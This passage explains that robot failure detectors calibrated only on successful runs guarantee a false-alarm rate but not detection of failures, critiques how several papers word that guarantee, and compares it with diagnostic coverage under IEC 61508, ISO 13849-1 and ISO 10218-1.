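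Any failures used to tune the detector belong in the report as well. This detector makes small random changes to the VLA's weights and measures how much the predicted actions then disagree. To choose the size of the changes for the real robot, the researchers used 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. The AUROC on these runs was 0.75 at the size they chose and 0.40 at three times that size, where successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones. A threshold calibrated on successes would have had the same false-alarm guarantee at either size, so the researchers needed the failures to make the choice. It would therefore be false to claim that the detector was developed without failure data, even though it was calibrated without any.

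### How papers word the guarantee

Xu and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a framework "with statistical guarantees" in their abstract and use the same phrase in their conclusion. In the introduction, they write more precisely of "statistical guarantees on false positive rates". The broader wording is true, because a guarantee exists. But the paper is about detecting failures, so someone who reads only the abstract would probably infer that the guarantee is about detecting them. Adding "on false alarms" after "guarantees" would prevent this.

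Agia and colleagues title their proposition "STAC has low FPR", where FPR is the false-alarm rate, and restrict it to new runs from the same distribution as the successful runs used for calibration. It gives readers no reason to infer anything about misses. They also describe failures in which the policy acts consistently but makes no progress as "undetectable by STAC".

Their introduction is easier to misread. They write that STAC and the video monitor together detect "over 97% of unknown failures" of a common type of policy, across simulated and real tasks. They call the failures unknown because the developers hadn't used them to build the monitor. A reader might instead expect the pair to catch 97% of whatever failures come up later, which no test could show. "Over 97% of the failures in our tests" would be safer.

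*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* has the clearest wording of the three. Immediately after stating the guarantee, it says that the guarantee "applies only to successful in-distribution rollouts" and that the evidence for changed conditions is empirical. A reader is unlikely to extend this guarantee to a new cup. However, they still have to work out that "only successful" leaves out every failure, so a sentence such as "we do not guarantee that the detector catches any failures" would be clearer.

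A paper that does bound misses can also be worded too favourably. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that existing calibration methods can create "a false sense of safety", but they write in their abstract that, on unfamiliar tasks, their bounds remain valid "in up to 86% of runs". That figure is the best result for the false-alarm limit. At another setting, the limit held in only 40% of the runs where the method set a threshold at all. A reader of the abstract would probably expect the bounds to hold in close to 86% of runs in general.

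### Why a false-alarm guarantee is still useful

Podolinsky and colleagues call the false-alarm rate "an operational metric" and the detection rate "a safety metric". The distinction is useful because a false-alarm guarantee does help with operating a robot economically, which is a legitimate goal.

Suppose a factory has 20 robots, each of which completes 200 successful runs a day. With a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5%, a manager can expect about 200 false alarms a day. If each takes two minutes to clear, that is nearly seven hours of work, or most of one person's shift. Without the guarantee, the manager would learn how many people to hire only after installing the detectors.

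As Agia and colleagues argue, a low false-alarm rate also makes warnings more trustworthy, provided the failure rate and the power stay the same.

Fewer false alarms can improve safety indirectly by giving workers less reason to switch the detector off. The standard ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German association of accident insurers, explains that designers must now minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions. Workers have an obvious motive to switch off a detector that stops one good run in three.

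The guarantee is also available before the robot has ever failed. A developer can't measure power at that stage, but a detector with a known false-alarm rate is still more useful than one with an arbitrary threshold. These are good reasons to use one-class calibration, though they don't support a claim about misses.

### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers who design safety systems for machines already have a measure for the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. Its name is diagnostic coverage. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, quotes the definition from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems whose second edition dates from 2010. In that definition, coverage is the fraction by which automatic tests reduce the probability of dangerous hardware failures. The entry also expresses this as a ratio, as does SICK's *Diagnostic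 coverage*:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures.

A dangerous failure in this sense is typically a fault in the safety system itself. For example, a relay might stick so that the emergency stop no longer cuts the power. If 10 such faults occur per million hours and the tests detect 9 of them, the coverage is 90%.

The current edition of ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), uses the same quantity, coverage, as one of several factors that determine how often a safety function fails dangerously. DGUV gives 60% for "low" coverage and 99% for "high". Analog Devices' *Diagnostics*, an engineer's blog post, compares "medium" with a 90% requirement in IEC 61508.

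The last column of the table shows how many dangerous failures a detector would have to catch, without missing any, to demonstrate each level with 95% confidence by testing alone. We added this calculation, which is not a procedure from the standards.

| Level | Dangerous failures detected | Test failures needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| Low | at least 60% | 6 |
| Medium | at least 90% | 29 |
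| High | at least 99% | 299 |

A false-alarm guarantee can't establish a detector's coverage, because the coverage ratio doesn't include successful runs. A detector that raises no alarm on 95% of successful runs could have any coverage from 0% to 100%, so the 95% figure doesn't qualify it as "medium".

Even a measured detection rate isn't automatically diagnostic coverage, because most task failures aren't dangerous. In the invented example, the detector caught 60 of 100 failures. Suppose 90 of the 100 were harmless, such as a nut left on the table, and in the other 10 the arm swung towards a person. If the detector caught 58 harmless failures and 2 dangerous ones, it would have detected only 20% of the dangerous failures. To claim coverage under either standard, the developer would also have to show that these 10 events count as dangerous failures of a safety function.

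DGUV says engineers must generally base the coverage figure on a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and what happens when it does. This is feasible for a relay, which can stick open or closed, but much harder for a robot handling objects, which can fail in too many ways to list. Even for conventional hardware, analysts sometimes can't show that every conceivable dangerous failure is detectable, which is why, according to DGUV, the highest coverage level is 99% and not 100%.

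The timing of a detection also matters. For one common design, ISO 13849-1 requires testing either at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or at the moment it is needed and in time to prevent the hazard. An alarm that comes after the robot arm has hit someone would not meet the second condition, although many robotics papers would count it as a detection.

DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so a developer won't find a procedure there for a learned detector. A draft of the companion standard (ISO, 2026) still refers to the 2023 edition.

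Industrial robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218-1. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is the third edition and replaces the 2011 edition. It clarifies the functional safety requirements, divides robots into two classes for those requirements, and includes a clause on detecting failures or faults in safety functions. The standard covers workplaces closed to the public. It excludes medical, service and consumer robots, among others, so it wouldn't apply to a surgical robot or to one that folds towels in someone's home.

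A factory can still use a learned detector to save time and spoil fewer parts. To protect people, the factory can rely on the conventional safety functions in ISO 10218-1, such as speed limits and protective stops, which engineers can analyse component by component.
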